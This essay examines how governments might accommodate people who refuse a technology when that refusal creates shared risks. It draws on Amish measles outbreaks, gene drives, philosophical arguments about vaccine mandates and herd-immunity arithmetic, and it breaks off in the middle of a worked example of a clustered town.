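# Accommodating people who refuse transformative technology when their refusal creates shared risks

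## What refusal is, and how it creates risks for others

Amish and conservative Mennonite families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, shop and do business every day with neighbours outside their churches, as Smith and Ungar reported in *As a historic measles outbreak hits Pennsylvania Amish country* (2026). Only about a quarter of the county's Amish had received the measles vaccine, according to a 2025 state estimate cited in Anabaptist World's *Two Amish infants die in Pennsylvania measles-associated cases*. In 2026 measles spread through the county and beyond it, and by 4 November the state had 1,467 cases across 45 of its 67 counties, according to Herriman's *Pennsylvania* (2026).

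When a powerful technology spreads, some people may decline it. A government can compel them to use it, leave them alone, or choose from a wide range of arrangements in between that let them refuse on certain terms. The choice is hard when their refusal endangers other people, or when other people's use of the technology endangers them. Governments have long experience of this problem with vaccines and with the Amish, but almost no experience of it with advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people now do, at or above expert level.

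A *refuser* is a person or community that declines a technology most others around them use, and an *adopter* is one that uses it. A *shared risk* is a danger that one side's choice about a technology creates for people who did not make that choice. An *accommodation* is any arrangement that lets refusers keep refusing, with or without conditions.

These labels describe someone's relation to one technology, so the same family can refuse one and adopt another. The Amish readily buy gas grills, shop tools and camping equipment, according to Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013). An Old Order Mennonite who spent two decades in health administration told Anabaptist World that his family vaccinated all its children while the next-door neighbours did not.

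The definition of a refuser also doesn't depend on motive. Most of the unvaccinated families this man knew had nothing against vaccines. He said "it's just too much bother," and that the father had gone without. Smith and Ungar also attribute the low rates more to culture and habit than to doctrine. Measles spreads as easily in an indifferent household as in a devout one, so motive has little effect on the size of the danger. It matters a good deal for the remedy, because a convenient clinic may be enough for a family that never got round to the vaccine but won't help if the family thinks vaccination is wrong.

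### Four situations

Take television. Old Order Amish churches reject it outright, out of a fear, Elizabethtown College explains, that mass media would bring foreign values into their culture. If a household loses anything by going without, the household bears the loss, and the neighbours' sets work as well as before. This is refusal that affects only the refuser, and a government has little to do except leave it alone. (Children in the household did not make the choice, which is a real complication.)

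An adult who refuses the measles vaccine can catch the disease and give it to a baby too young to be vaccinated, or to a neighbour who can't be vaccinated because of an illness. Neither of them had any part in the decision. Accommodating the refusal puts people like them at risk, and they can reasonably ask what the refuser will do in return.

Adopters can also create risks for refusers. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei's 2024 essay on the good that AI might do, suggests that health campaigns could end some diseases by wiping out the mosquitoes that carry them. One method is a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so that it spreads through a wild population. This appeals to Amodei because it takes one or a few central actions, while an ordinary campaign has to treat millions of people one by one. But without individual treatment, individuals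 have nothing to decline. A village that objects gets the altered mosquitoes along with everyone else, and it suffers too if the release damages something it depends on. The objectors need some form of protection, or a say before the release. Excusing them from a duty would not help, because nobody has asked them to do anything.

Some refusers object to anyone using the technology. Brian Boyd, in The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, calls for a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill their targets without a human decision. Excusing Boyd from building or operating these weapons would not meet his objection, because other people would still have them. A personal exemption also cannot satisfy people who want no one to build advanced AI, since they want a rule that binds everyone. Some of these refusers believe the act itself is wrong. Others believe that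 use anywhere endangers everyone, and if they are right about the danger, they also have a claim to protection because adopters are putting them at risk.

Much of the disagreement in any real case is about which of these situations applies. Someone who thinks a vaccine protects only the person who takes it will see refusal as a private matter, like refusing television, while someone who thinks an unvaccinated child endangers the whole school will not. Much of their disagreement is about how measles spreads, even though it appears to be about liberty.

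### How the Amish choose technologies

Writers on AI who want a model of selective refusal often turn to the Amish. The internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman did so in Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), after testing a Google tool that summarised research papers well enough to make him somewhat alarmed about his own future as a scholar. In May 2026 Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted a colleague, Chad Whitacre, who intended to become "AI Amish". Whitacre meant living as people did in 1980, with a car and electric light but without AI or the internet. The comparison is useful only with some knowledge of Amish practice, which is more procedural than most outsiders suppose.

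Each Amish church district keeps its own *Ordnung* (German for "order"), or rule of life, so there is no single Amish policy. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the North American population at 421,200 in June 2026, in 3,285 districts of roughly 20 to 40 households each. The *Ordnung* covers clothing, leisure and media as well as machinery. Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* describes it as usually unwritten and passed on by practice and word of mouth. Members promise to obey it when they are baptised.

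Amish church members often have a new device before the church has ruled on it. The bishop decides which questions go to a members' meeting, according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, and can decline to take one up, though strong feeling in the congregation puts pressure on him. The leaders may tolerate the device for a while, or wait to see how it affects another district that has allowed it. Twice a year, two weeks before communion, the congregation goes through the whole Ordnung and each member is asked to agree to it. The bishop recites it from memory with help from the deacon and ministers, as an Amish man explains in Amish America's *How do Amish review the unwritten Ordnung?*. The congregation must be in unity before communion, so a dispute over a telephone can delay the church's central rite. The same man estimates that Amish practice generally moves toward modern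 life, 10 to 30 years behind the rest of America.

Ministers visit a member who breaks the rule and ask him to "put away" the forbidden thing. If he persists, the bishop may excommunicate him, and other members then shun him. He can return by confessing, usually after about six weeks.

Amish districts often approve a technology with limits. Many separate owning from using: a member may ride in a car but not own one, or use a computer at a non-Amish employer's office but not keep one at home. Lindsay Ems, drawing on three years among Amish communities, describes a more inventive compromise in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*. About 100 construction crews left one settlement each morning and needed to make calls from the road. Several ministers, who feared private text messages and pornography, wanted members to give up cell phones. The compromise was the "black-box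 phone", a landline handset wired to the cellular network and powered from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The phone is deliberately inconvenient. It is bulky, the crew shares it, everyone nearby can hear the call, and it cannot send a text or open a web page.

Ems concludes that the Amish care far less about what a technology is or how it works than about what adopting it would do to their community. According to Elizabethtown College, for example, they object to owning cars because easy travel would pull apart a community that relying on horses keeps local.

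This process runs less smoothly than admirers suggest. Ems repeatedly met people who owned cell phones although their churches had rules against them. Allen Hoover, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the word processor he released for Plain customers (the Amish and conservative Mennonite groups known for modest dress and limited use of technology) was the star of a trade show, but some Plain communities banned it. AI is now going through the same process. Erik German, in QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), visited a church in Holmes County, Ohio, that forbids smartphones and social media but permits e-bikes, flip phones and filtered internet access. Its minister had used a chatbot to write his wife a Valentine. A young man from the same extended family called ChatGPT's telephone number from a flip phone to research an excavator,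 according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. Such users are few. A local historian estimates that under half of the county's Amish are online and that fewer than one in ten of those have tried generative AI.

Admirers of the model rarely mention that it leaves out risks to outsiders. In all these accounts, members weigh what a technology will do to their own families and church, but not what their choice might do to people outside, who have no vote at the members' meeting. This omission is a serious fault for vaccines, though not for telephones and televisions. Members may also hardly use the careful procedure when deciding about vaccines, since so many families are following habit.

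### "Amistics"

Boyd's summer 2024 essay in *The New Atlantis* is the fullest attempt to turn Amish practice into advice about AI. It takes the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's 2015 novel *Seveneves*, where people in the far future use it for each culture's choices about which technologies to live with. In Stephenson's telling, most cultures make these choices without noticing, while the Amish make them consciously.

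Boyd builds the case by rejecting two other ways of deciding. The first is to seek a single ethics of AI on behalf of all humanity, as the large AI companies do in their published principles. Boyd objects that whoever frames the options holds the power, however many people are consulted. The second is to speak for the oppressed against those companies, which Boyd thinks can never produce a stable order because any new authority is open to the same attack. Boyd would instead let cultures decide, meaning groups small enough to share a view of the good life and large enough for their choices to count. Each group would settle what it wants AI to serve, then work out which uses serve that. Boyd would even have researchers build several AI systems, each trained in one moral tradition, instead of one system for everybody. The groups would follow a rule of "live and let live" toward one another.

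That rule works for a parents' pact about smartphones, but it fails when one group's choice affects another, as Boyd's own example of autonomous weapons shows. The essay proposes a ban for all or, failing that, international limits on machines that target human beings, rather than letting each culture choose for itself. Amistics is a good account of how a community can refuse well, but it offers little guidance on what the community and its neighbours owe each other afterwards.

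Ems does not think anyone can copy the whole Amish system elsewhere. She cautions that Amish children get relatively little formal education, medicine is limited, churches enforce gender roles strictly, and shunning can be devastating.

### Amodei's opt-out problem

Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers refusal from the adopters' point of view. In the section of *Machines of Loving Grace* on economic development and poverty, he briefly discusses what he calls "the opt-out problem": people may decline the benefits that AI makes possible, much as the anti-vaccine movement declines vaccines. He fears a vicious circle in which the people least able to make good decisions refuse the tools that would improve their decisions, and the gap widens until it creates a "dystopian underclass".

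He does not think it is ethical to coerce them. He would try to improve public understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. He expects the problem to "peter out" because movements against technology have historically been "more bark than bite", and most individuals eventually adopt a useful product. He says the technologies that opponents have held back tend to be ones like nuclear power, where the decision is collective.

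The Amish record supports about half of that forecast. The Amish population grew by 32 percent between 2017 and 2026, Elizabethtown College estimates, and 85 percent or more of Amish children join the church as adults. The Amish do refuse fewer technologies over time, though not always because they have changed their minds about the merits. Adopting a technology under pressure to stay in business is weak evidence of consent. *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, by Maggie Harrison Dupré, quotes an Amish metal fabricator with about 30 employees who said that with only a fax machine and voicemail "I'd have to shut my doors."

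Refusal can also be narrower than Amodei's passage allows. In a commentary on the essay, Richard North (2025) points out that a person might reasonably reject AI's effects on social media but accept its medical benefits. That person has opted out of part of AI without obviously falling behind.

The larger omission is risk to third parties. Amodei uses vaccine refusal as his comparison but, apart from a parenthetical remark that some researchers think an underclass of refusers would undermine democracy, he discusses only the harm that refusers do to themselves. Yet vaccine refusal is the standard case of a choice that harms bystanders, which is why governments that would never force a medicine on an adult for his own good still require vaccines for school. The principle "do not coerce" needs much more argument when refusers harm others than when they harm only themselves. The passage also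 does not consider refusers whom adopters put at risk, though gene drives, a possible example, appear a few paragraphs earlier.

### The order of work

Designing a fair accommodation has to start with who endangers whom, because that determines which side owes something to the other. The next consideration is the size of the danger, which depends partly on how concentrated the refusers are. A few scattered through a city may add almost no risk, while the same number in one school can start an outbreak. A community that looks separate may still endanger outsiders.

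It makes sense to set the terms of an exemption, a legal release from a duty that binds everyone else, only once those facts are known. Courts ask their own questions before granting one, and sometimes a substitute duty, a different obligation that serves the same purpose, can avoid the dispute. Refusers also need protection when their neighbours' technology threatens them, as do children and members who want to leave within refusing communities. Vaccine policy and the law on the Amish provide evidence on these steps. Advanced AI comes last because there is little direct evidence on it, and each comparison is only as good as the similarity between the two risks.

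## Deciding who endangers whom and what each side owes

Nobody has a claim against anyone when a person goes without television, but neighbours may have a claim against someone who refuses the measles vaccine. With a gene drive, the person who refuses it may have a claim against the neighbours who use it.

Most liberal writers start with the harm principle, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Under this principle, society may force people to act against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. People may therefore refuse television, since their refusal harms no one else. But the principle doesn't settle whether they may refuse measles vaccination, because a risk is not yet a harm, and an unvaccinated man can shop in the same supermarket for forty years without infecting anyone. Mill thought a "definite risk of damage" could justify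 interference, but almost everything people do puts someone at some risk, and he gave no way of telling how much is too much.

*Libertarianism and Collective Action* (2018), in discussing compulsory vaccination, quotes a rule proposed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson: exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Under this rule, driving is acceptable because even people who never drive eat food delivered by truck, but leaving a bomb in the street is not, even if its chance of exploding is only 1 in 10,000.

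Vaccine refusal is harder to classify than either case because Hansson's rule gives a different answer depending on how the refusal is described. It fails if described as going unvaccinated, which gives the neighbours nothing, but passes if described as part of a general freedom to decline medical treatment, which is worth something to everyone.

### Imposing a risk or withholding a protection

Suppose an infant catches measles at a nursery from an unvaccinated four-year-old. The four-year-old's parents may have endangered the infant, or they may only have failed to protect it. The difference matters because nearly everyone thinks the state may stop people from hurting strangers, but many doubt that it may require people to help them.

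To harm someone is to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the baseline problem is deciding what "otherwise" means. If the four-year-old had stayed at home, the infant would have been safer, so by that comparison the parents imposed a risk. If nobody had invented the vaccine, the infant would have been in far more danger, so by that comparison the parents only declined to add to a benefit. One could also compare them with other parents in town and conclude that they fell short of a standard the rest were relying on.

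The stay-at-home comparison is the most useful because it separates two complaints that are often confused. An unvaccinated family living alone on an island adds nothing to the population's immunity but endangers no one. If the family takes the bus to school, it still adds nothing and may also infect other passengers. Compelling the island family to vaccinate requires an argument about fair shares, whereas an argument about danger may be enough for the family on the bus. American practice roughly fits this distinction, since vaccination is required there for enrolment in public school (Giubilini 2019, *An Argument for Compulsory Vaccination*).

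The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that refusers impose risk on others rather than merely failing to help them. His *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination* (2016) compares them to private astronauts who visit a planet that may carry deadly germs, drink untreated water there, return home a day later, refuse quarantine and drop their children at daycare. The comparison is unfair to most refusers in one respect, as Brennan partly concedes, because quarantine applies to people who are probably infected, while a vaccine mandate also covers people who have not been exposed to the disease.

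Kowalik (2022), in *Ethics of vaccine refusal*, uses the opposite baseline. Kowalik treats the unvaccinated body as a healthy, innate condition and argues that a mandate therefore discriminates against people for their natural state. This argument fits a person who is alone better than one in a crowded classroom during an outbreak, who could infect others.

For the gene drive, the comparison gives the opposite result. Without the release, the village would have kept the mosquitoes it had. The release changes the villagers' surroundings although they have done nothing, so they have the claim if it goes wrong. The town next door can reply that malaria will continue in both places if the village blocks the release.

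### Coase's cattle

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm between neighbours is reciprocal, because stopping A from harming B harms A. He therefore thought we should decide which harm to allow, rather than ask only how to restrain the party that causes the damage.

His main example is a cattle-raiser and a crop farmer on adjoining land with no fence. Crops sell at $1 a ton, and a fence would cost $9 a year. The damage grows with the herd:

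| Steers | Crops lost each year | Loss added by the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for crop damage, a third steer costs him $3 in ruined crops, and he keeps it only if it earns more than that after his other expenses. If the law instead lets cattle roam, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of the third steer, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 under either rule, so he ends up with the same herd. With four steers, a fence would cost less than the damage.

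Sometimes the cheapest remedy is for the victim to move. Coase imagines land that yields $12 of crops for $10 of costs, a gain of $2. If cattle destroy $3 worth of the crops and the cattle-raiser must pay for the damage, both sides gain if he instead pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land unplanted.

All this assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase calls "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When that costs too much, rights tend to stay with whoever the law first gave them to. This applies to measles, since a refusing family can't negotiate with every infant on the bus. Coase accepts that in such cases direct government regulation may work better.

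His argument helps in designing an accommodation because it brings more solutions into consideration. During an outbreak, the unvaccinated child could stay at home, the vulnerable infant could stay at home, or the school could move a class. The person who caused the problem may not be the one who can solve it with the least burden. The example also shows that a legal rule can decide who pays even when it doesn't change what anyone does.

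But Coase measures the outcome by the value of production. A parent who thinks vaccination is a sin may refuse to name a price. A poor family can offer little for its baby's safety, but few people would conclude that this weakens the baby's claim.

### Nozick's compensation principle

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asks when people's rights allow them to forbid a risky activity. He considers a man with epilepsy who wants to drive. The man might never have a seizure at the wheel, and a ban would take away something that most people have. Nozick argues that others may forbid him to drive if they compensate him for the disadvantage.

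The duty to compensate people for a ban applies only when the banned activity is common and important to their lives, and the ban leaves them seriously worse off than everyone else. Nobody owes compensation to a man whom the police stop from playing Russian roulette on passers-by. Compensation also does not have to cover every loss. An epileptic who is banned from driving should be able to get around by other means, but nobody has to pay him for the lost pleasure of driving.

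Suppose a town bars 20 unvaccinated children from its school, and teaching each of them at home costs $4,000 a year. The town's other 2,000 households gain the safety, so on Nozick's principle they would owe the families $80,000 a year in total, or $40 per household. That looks like a bargain, since the school is safer and the families can go on refusing.

Unlike an epileptic, who can't stop being epileptic, these parents could end their disadvantage any afternoon at a free clinic, so the other households may reasonably ask why they should pay. The parents may answer that they can no more use the clinic than the epileptic can drive, because they believe the vaccine is wrong. The dispute depends on whether a conviction is like a medical condition, and Nozick's example can't settle that. Paying $4,000 a year might also lead a few families to claim convictions they don't hold.

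The principle gives much less support to forcing a refuser to adopt. Barring a child from school leaves the family an alternative that money can pay for, whereas compulsory vaccination leaves none. Money might make up for a lost morning's work, and an injury fund might satisfy a parent who fears side effects. (Giubilini points out that the United States, the United Kingdom and the Scandinavian countries have such funds.) But perhaps no payment could compensate a parent who believes the injection is a grave sin. In that case, someone who follows Nozick should support excluding the child from school but not compulsory vaccination.

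The condition about what people generally do also makes the principle less favorable to new technology. If objectors stop the first gene drive release, its promoters are owed no payment, because they haven't lost something that everyone else enjoys. If such releases later became routine, promoters who were stopped from making the same release could be owed one.

### The case for compulsory vaccination

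Giubilini uses a distinction from the vaccine-policy writers Mark Navin and Mark Largent. Under a *mandatory* policy, the state withholds something valuable, such as a school place, from people who refuse vaccination, while a *compulsory* policy makes refusal illegal. Giubilini argues for compulsory vaccination, but not for vaccinating anyone by force.

In *A defense of compulsory vaccination*, Flanigan (2014) compares refusing vaccination to firing a gun into the air. In one case, a neighbour celebrates the Fourth of July by shooting at the sky, and a falling bullet hits you in the shoulder. In the other, a friend brings her unvaccinated children, who have whooping cough, to a party, and your children catch it despite having had the vaccine, which is only about 85 percent effective. Neither the neighbour nor the friend meant any harm, and on most days their actions would have caused none.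 Flanigan argues that if the state may stop the shooting, it may also require the vaccine.

Giubilini accepts the comparison between refusing vaccination and firing a gun around other people when few of them are immune. An infection dies out once the share of immune people reaches the herd-immunity threshold, which is about 95 percent for measles. Above that threshold, he says, the shooter is firing among people in good bulletproof jackets. The remaining danger may be too small to outweigh a right to refuse.

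#### One person's share

Outbreaks result from many refusals together, so it is difficult to blame any one of them. Brennan tries to solve this problem with a thought experiment. Ten sharpshooters are about to kill a child, each with a shot that would be fatal by itself, and they invite you to fire an eleventh. Your shot would make no difference to the child, but it would still be wrong to join in, and anyone could rightly stop you. Brennan explains this by the "clean hands principle", a duty not to take part in a collectively harmful activity even when your own contribution is negligible. The duty is sometimes enforceable, and it applies when the group's activity only risks harm as well as when harm is certain.

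*Libertarianism and Collective Action* rejects the example because the eleventh bullet would have killed the child on its own, which is enough to condemn the person who fires it, whereas one refusal would not cause an outbreak. A closer parallel is a crowd of hobbyists who each send a harmless scrap of code to the same website, until there are enough scraps that it may crash. The paper grants that Brennan's principle may apply there, but only as the numbers approach the danger point. On this view, a government may compel vaccination when coverage is falling toward the threshold, and should stop once coverage has recovered. I suspect few health departments would want to administer a law that switches on and off.

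Pierik (2018), in *Mandatory Vaccination*, argues that governments should protect herd immunity as a common good, and has since defended mandates at greater length with Marcel Verweij, partly on Mill's harm principle. Bernstein (2026), in *Herd Immunity and the Harm Principle*, replies that they must choose between two readings of the principle. If the state may stop only harmful acts, their argument fails, because one refusal makes no meaningful difference to herd immunity. If it may stop any act that adds up to a harmful result when enough people do it, their argument works, but so do arguments for banning pornography or requiring motorcycle helmets to save on hospital bills. White (2026), in *Free Riding on the Harm Principle*, adds compulsory exercise to the list, since obesity also strains a health service that everyone needs. Bernstein doesn't oppose mandates, but he thinks theories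 of justice can support them better than the harm principle can.

These objections are right about herd immunity, which is a property of a whole population and barely changes with one refusal. They are less convincing about measles infection, because the disease passes from one particular person to another. *Libertarianism and Collective Action* describes a chain in which A infects E, and E infects J, who had no choice about being unvaccinated. It rightly notes that E's refusal was not enough to infect J, since E also had to catch the disease from somebody. But if E had taken a fully effective vaccine, the chain would have ended before it reached J.

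In a real town, J might have caught it from someone else, and *Kantian political philosophy, coercion, and public health* considers indirect infection through several refusers more likely than direct infection. So a single refuser has a small chance of making a very large difference to someone. The same is true of drunk drivers, most of whom get home safely. The size of that chance is what matters, and it depends on the place.

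#### Refusal as tax evasion

Giubilini bases his own case on fairness, because the danger shrinks as vaccination coverage rises. One person's unpaid taxes won't close a hospital, but the state still makes everyone pay because the burden on each person is small, the combined money prevents serious harm, and people should share the burden fairly. He thinks the same reasoning applies to vaccination. Measles kills about 1 in 5,000 of those who catch it in rich countries, while the most serious allergic reactions to the vaccine affect fewer than one person in a million.

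This argument applies even to the family on the island, or at least to the refuser in a town where nearly everyone is immune, but it is weaker there. Giubilini reports that the United Kingdom reached 95 percent coverage for the measles vaccine in 2017 without compelling anyone. When coverage is that high, compelling the remaining few mainly makes things fairer. He also discusses a lottery that would exempt perhaps 2 percent of the population from vaccination, the most that herd immunity allows. He would accept it if people were also willing to exempt a few citizens from tax by lottery, but he doubts they are.

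In *The Case against compulsory vaccination*, Steinhoff (2024) contrasts a tax, which takes some of a person's money for a time, with a vaccine, which makes a permanent change inside the body. Steinhoff also argues that the harsh measures people may use against an actual attacker are not permissible against someone who is only a statistical threat.

Giubilini grants that the right to bodily integrity is stronger than any right that taxation violates, but denies that it is close to absolute. He points out that courts order blood transfusions for children and that health workers have to be vaccinated. These examples are not enough to support his claim, because the transfusion saves the child who receives it and a health worker can find another job.

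Kowalik goes much further than Steinhoff, giving autonomy over one's own body absolute priority. On this view no mandate is ever justified, even for a vaccine with no medical risk. Gooch and Graber (2024), in *Compulsory vaccination protects autonomy*, accept Kowalik's main premises but argue that autonomy, viewed more widely, leaves room for compulsion. Kowalik's rule would also forbid a mandate during a plague that threatened to kill half the population, and most people who value bodily integrity would accept one against a much smaller threat.

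Bodily integrity is better understood as a limit on what the neighbours may demand than as a reason to dismiss their claim. They need much less justification to ask an unvaccinated person to stay away from a maternity ward than to require an injection.

### Barry's case against exemptions

Even if a vaccination law is justified, lawmakers must still decide whether to excuse people who object on grounds of conscience. The political philosopher Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), thought they usually should not. In his view, if a law protects something important enough to justify binding people, that is normally a reason to bind everyone. If the case for an exception is very strong, he thought, there probably shouldn't be a law.

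Barry's best-known example is the British rule that exempts turban-wearing Sikhs from wearing motorcycle helmets. He argues that if the state is right to make riders protect their heads, the rule should cover Sikhs too, and if adults may take their own risks, everyone should be free to ride without a helmet.

Barry also didn't think a law was unfair just because it burdened some people more than others, since nearly all laws do. Someone whose religion forbids driving has the opportunity to drive and declines it, unlike someone who can't drive because of a disability. If that is right, refusing parents are not like Nozick's epileptic, and the town owes them nothing. Barry accepted some exemptions as practical politics, but not as something justice required.

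The best answer to Barry is that some rules can fully achieve their purpose even with a few exemptions. A helmet law protects one fewer person each time it exempts someone. But suppose a vaccination law aims at herd immunity, which requires immunising 95 percent of a population. If 97 percent can be immunised, the state can exempt 2 percent and still achieve herd immunity. Both the law and the exemption are then justified, a combination that should be rare if Barry is right.

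Someone still has to decide who gets the available exemptions. People who can't have the vaccine for medical reasons come first, and in the example they already account for the missing 3 percent. A lottery for any remaining exemptions would treat everyone else alike, but it would excuse some people who don't much mind the vaccine and compel others to do what they believe is gravely wrong. Reserving those exemptions for conscientious objectors would spare the people whom compulsion would burden most.

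Giubilini reports that Brennan gives four reasons for excusing conscientious objectors from military service, including respect for ideological minorities and the state's duty to answer to reasonable people who disagree with it. These reasons apply well enough to people who refuse transformative technology.

Giubilini argues that an objector's distress about a vaccine doesn't make the duty to vaccinate too demanding, because if strong feelings could do that, almost any duty would be too demanding for somebody. This is a good reason not to let objectors decide for themselves how much they are owed, but a weaker reason to ignore their distress when some people can be exempted without vaccination falling below the herd immunity threshold. Exemptions can be defended this way only for as many objectors as the threshold allows, and only if their children aren't concentrated in the same schools.

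### Questions for a decision-maker

1. Would other people be safer if the refuser stayed away? If not, there is no shared risk to argue about. As *Herd immunity, vaccination and moral obligation* points out, the case for coercion depends partly on how far the particular vaccine prevents harm to others. Giubilini would still ask whether the refuser is leaving a fair share of the work to others. If adopters are the ones creating the danger, the question applies to them.

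2. How large is the danger here and now? For the 2018 reply to Brennan this decides nearly everything, and compulsion has to wait until coverage nears the threshold. Flanigan's argument also gets weaker as coverage rises. Giubilini's tax argument hardly changes, and Kowalik would forbid compulsion at any level.

3. Who could remove the danger at the lowest cost? Coase would consider the victim as readily as the refuser. Someone who believes the infant has a right to be on the bus will object to sending it home, even if that is cheaper.

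4. What exactly would the refuser have to do? Steinhoff draws a sharp line between paying money and accepting an injection. Giubilini sees a difference too, but thinks a good enough purpose can outweigh it. A government that can get the safety it needs by restricting where people go has no need to settle this dispute.

5. Can the rule succeed with some people excused? Barry would expect the answer to be no, or else would doubt the need for the rule. Where there is room, a defender of conscience would give it to the people with the deepest objections, and a strict egalitarian would draw lots. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would leave communities largely alone so long as members are free to leave, but that freedom doesn't protect an infant outside the community.

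6. Who pays? On Nozick's principle, the people who gain the safety compensate those they restrict, at least when the restriction takes away something normal and important. Barry would leave the cost of a belief with the believer. For the 20 children kept out of school, that is the difference between a bill of $40 for every other household and a bill of $4,000 a child for the parents.

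## Measuring the danger a refusing group creates

Neighbours need to know how much danger a refusing group creates before they can settle what it owes them. Multiplying one refuser's risk by the number of refusers usually gives the wrong answer, because in some cases a single refusal undoes everyone else's effort, while in others most of a population can refuse without harming anyone.

### How refusals add up

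In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1985) studied how individual contributions combine into something a whole community shares. Suppose three towns put in 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. If they are raising money for a shared hospital, the total of 16 counts. If each town maintains its own stretch of one flood bank, the water comes through at the lowest point, so all three are only as safe as the town that put in 2. Hirshleifer writes the flood-bank case as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what contributor i puts in and X is what the community gets. If each town is looking for a cure that the others can copy, only the best effort, 9, counts.

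| | Total | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three contribute | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| The town giving 2 refuses | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| The town giving 5 refuses | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| The town giving 9 refuses | 7 | 0 | 5 |

If a town refuses to contribute to the hospital, the others lose whatever it would have given. If any town refuses to help with the flood bank, even the smallest, the others lose all the protection. With the cure, two of the three towns can refuse and nobody loses anything. A gene drive is similar, since a village that declines to make its own release does its neighbours no harm. Refusal matters in a best-shot case if the refuser had the best chance of success, or if everybody leaves the work to somebody else.

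Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested how people behave under each pattern. As theory predicted, free-riding was least common in weakest-link games, where anyone who holds back suffers too, and most common in best-shot games. This offers no reassurance about people who refuse on principle. A town that thinks flood banks are sinful won't build one merely because it would be flooded too. Weakest-link dangers are therefore the hardest to reconcile with conscientious refusal, even though ordinary free-riding is least common there.

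Many real cases fall in between. Weakest-link and best-shot are the extremes of wider families of "weaker link" and "better shot" cases, according to *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007). Protection against measles depends mostly on the total number of immune people, because each one adds some protection. But measles is also partly a weaker-link case, because an outbreak can take hold in the least immune school even when the rest of town is well protected.

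### The herd-immunity threshold

The *basic reproduction number*, or R0, is the average number of people one infected person would infect in a population where nobody is immune. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, warn that it depends on how people live and mix as well as on the germ, so it is not a biological constant. It also doesn't measure how severe the disease is. Vaccination doesn't change R0, but it does change the *effective* reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each case infects given existing immunity.

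The threshold follows from these two numbers in a few steps. Let p be the share of the population that is immune. If people mix evenly, a share p of those whom a case would have infected are immune, and only the remaining 1 − p can catch the disease. So:

R = R0 × (1 − p)

An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person, which means R0 × (1 − p) must be less than 1. Rearranging gives:

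p > 1 − 1/R0

For R0 = 15, the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/15, or 93.3 percent. At that level, a case that would have infected 15 people infects only one, because the other 14 are immune.

The 93.3 percent threshold for measles is approximate because it assumes an R0 of 15, and estimates of R0 vary widely. Fifteen is a common choice, and the instructions for a simulated Vermont outbreak in *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (2026) give it as typical. *Clustering of susceptible individuals within households can drive measles outbreaks* gives the traditional range as 12 to 18, which puts the threshold between 91.7 and 94.4 percent and explains the usual target of 95 percent. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* drew on 172 surveys of immunity in 57 countries and reported estimates from 0.93 to 147. Fewer than 13 percent of the surveys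 had a middle estimate inside the traditional range.

The threshold is also the share of people who must be immune, not the share vaccinated. If a vaccine works in 97 percent of people, 96.2 percent of the population must take it for 93.3 percent to be immune.

The derivation depends most on even mixing, the assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Fine, Eames and Heymann point out in *Herd Immunity* that writers variously use "herd immunity" to mean the share of people who are immune, the threshold, or a pattern of immunity that should keep an infection from invading. The distinction matters because two towns with the same share of immune people can have very different outbreaks.

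### A town with 5,000 refusers

In a hypothetical town of 100,000, 5,000 people refuse the measles vaccine and have no immunity from past infection. Another 950 people, 1 percent of the remaining 95,000, are also susceptible. R0 is 15, everyone has the same number of contacts, and nobody stays home or gets vaccinated once the disease arrives.

If the refusers mix evenly with everyone else, 5,950 people out of 100,000 (5.95 percent) can catch measles. Each case infects an average of R = 15 × 0.0595, or about 0.89 others, so outbreaks die out. The first case leads to about 0.89 more, those lead to 0.89 × 0.89, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − R), or about 9 cases. One or two of these would be among outsiders (people who are not refusers).

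The same calculation shows how much difference a few more refusers would make, if the town's population stays at 100,000:

| Refusers | People each case infects | Average outbreak from one imported case |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 2.5 cases |
| 4,000 | 0.74 | 4 cases |
| 5,000 | 0.89 | 9 cases |
| 5,500 | 0.97 | 30 cases |

Going from 3,000 refusers to 5,000 adds about 7 cases to the average outbreak, while the next 500 refusers add about 21. At roughly 5,700 the town crosses the threshold, and one traveller can start an epidemic. The effect of a single refusal, which philosophers debate, therefore depends on how many other people refuse. The result is also sensitive to R0. If R0 were 17 instead of 15, which is well within the traditional range, 5,000 refusers would already be enough for a large outbreak.

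Now suppose the refusers make 80 percent of their contacts with one another, because they share a school, a church and a circle of friends. The town still has 5,000 refusers and is still 94 percent immune. An early case among the refusers would infect 15 people if nobody were immune, and 12 of those 15 are now fellow refusers, all of them susceptible. Each early case therefore infects 12 others, and nearly all 5,000 refusers eventually fall ill.

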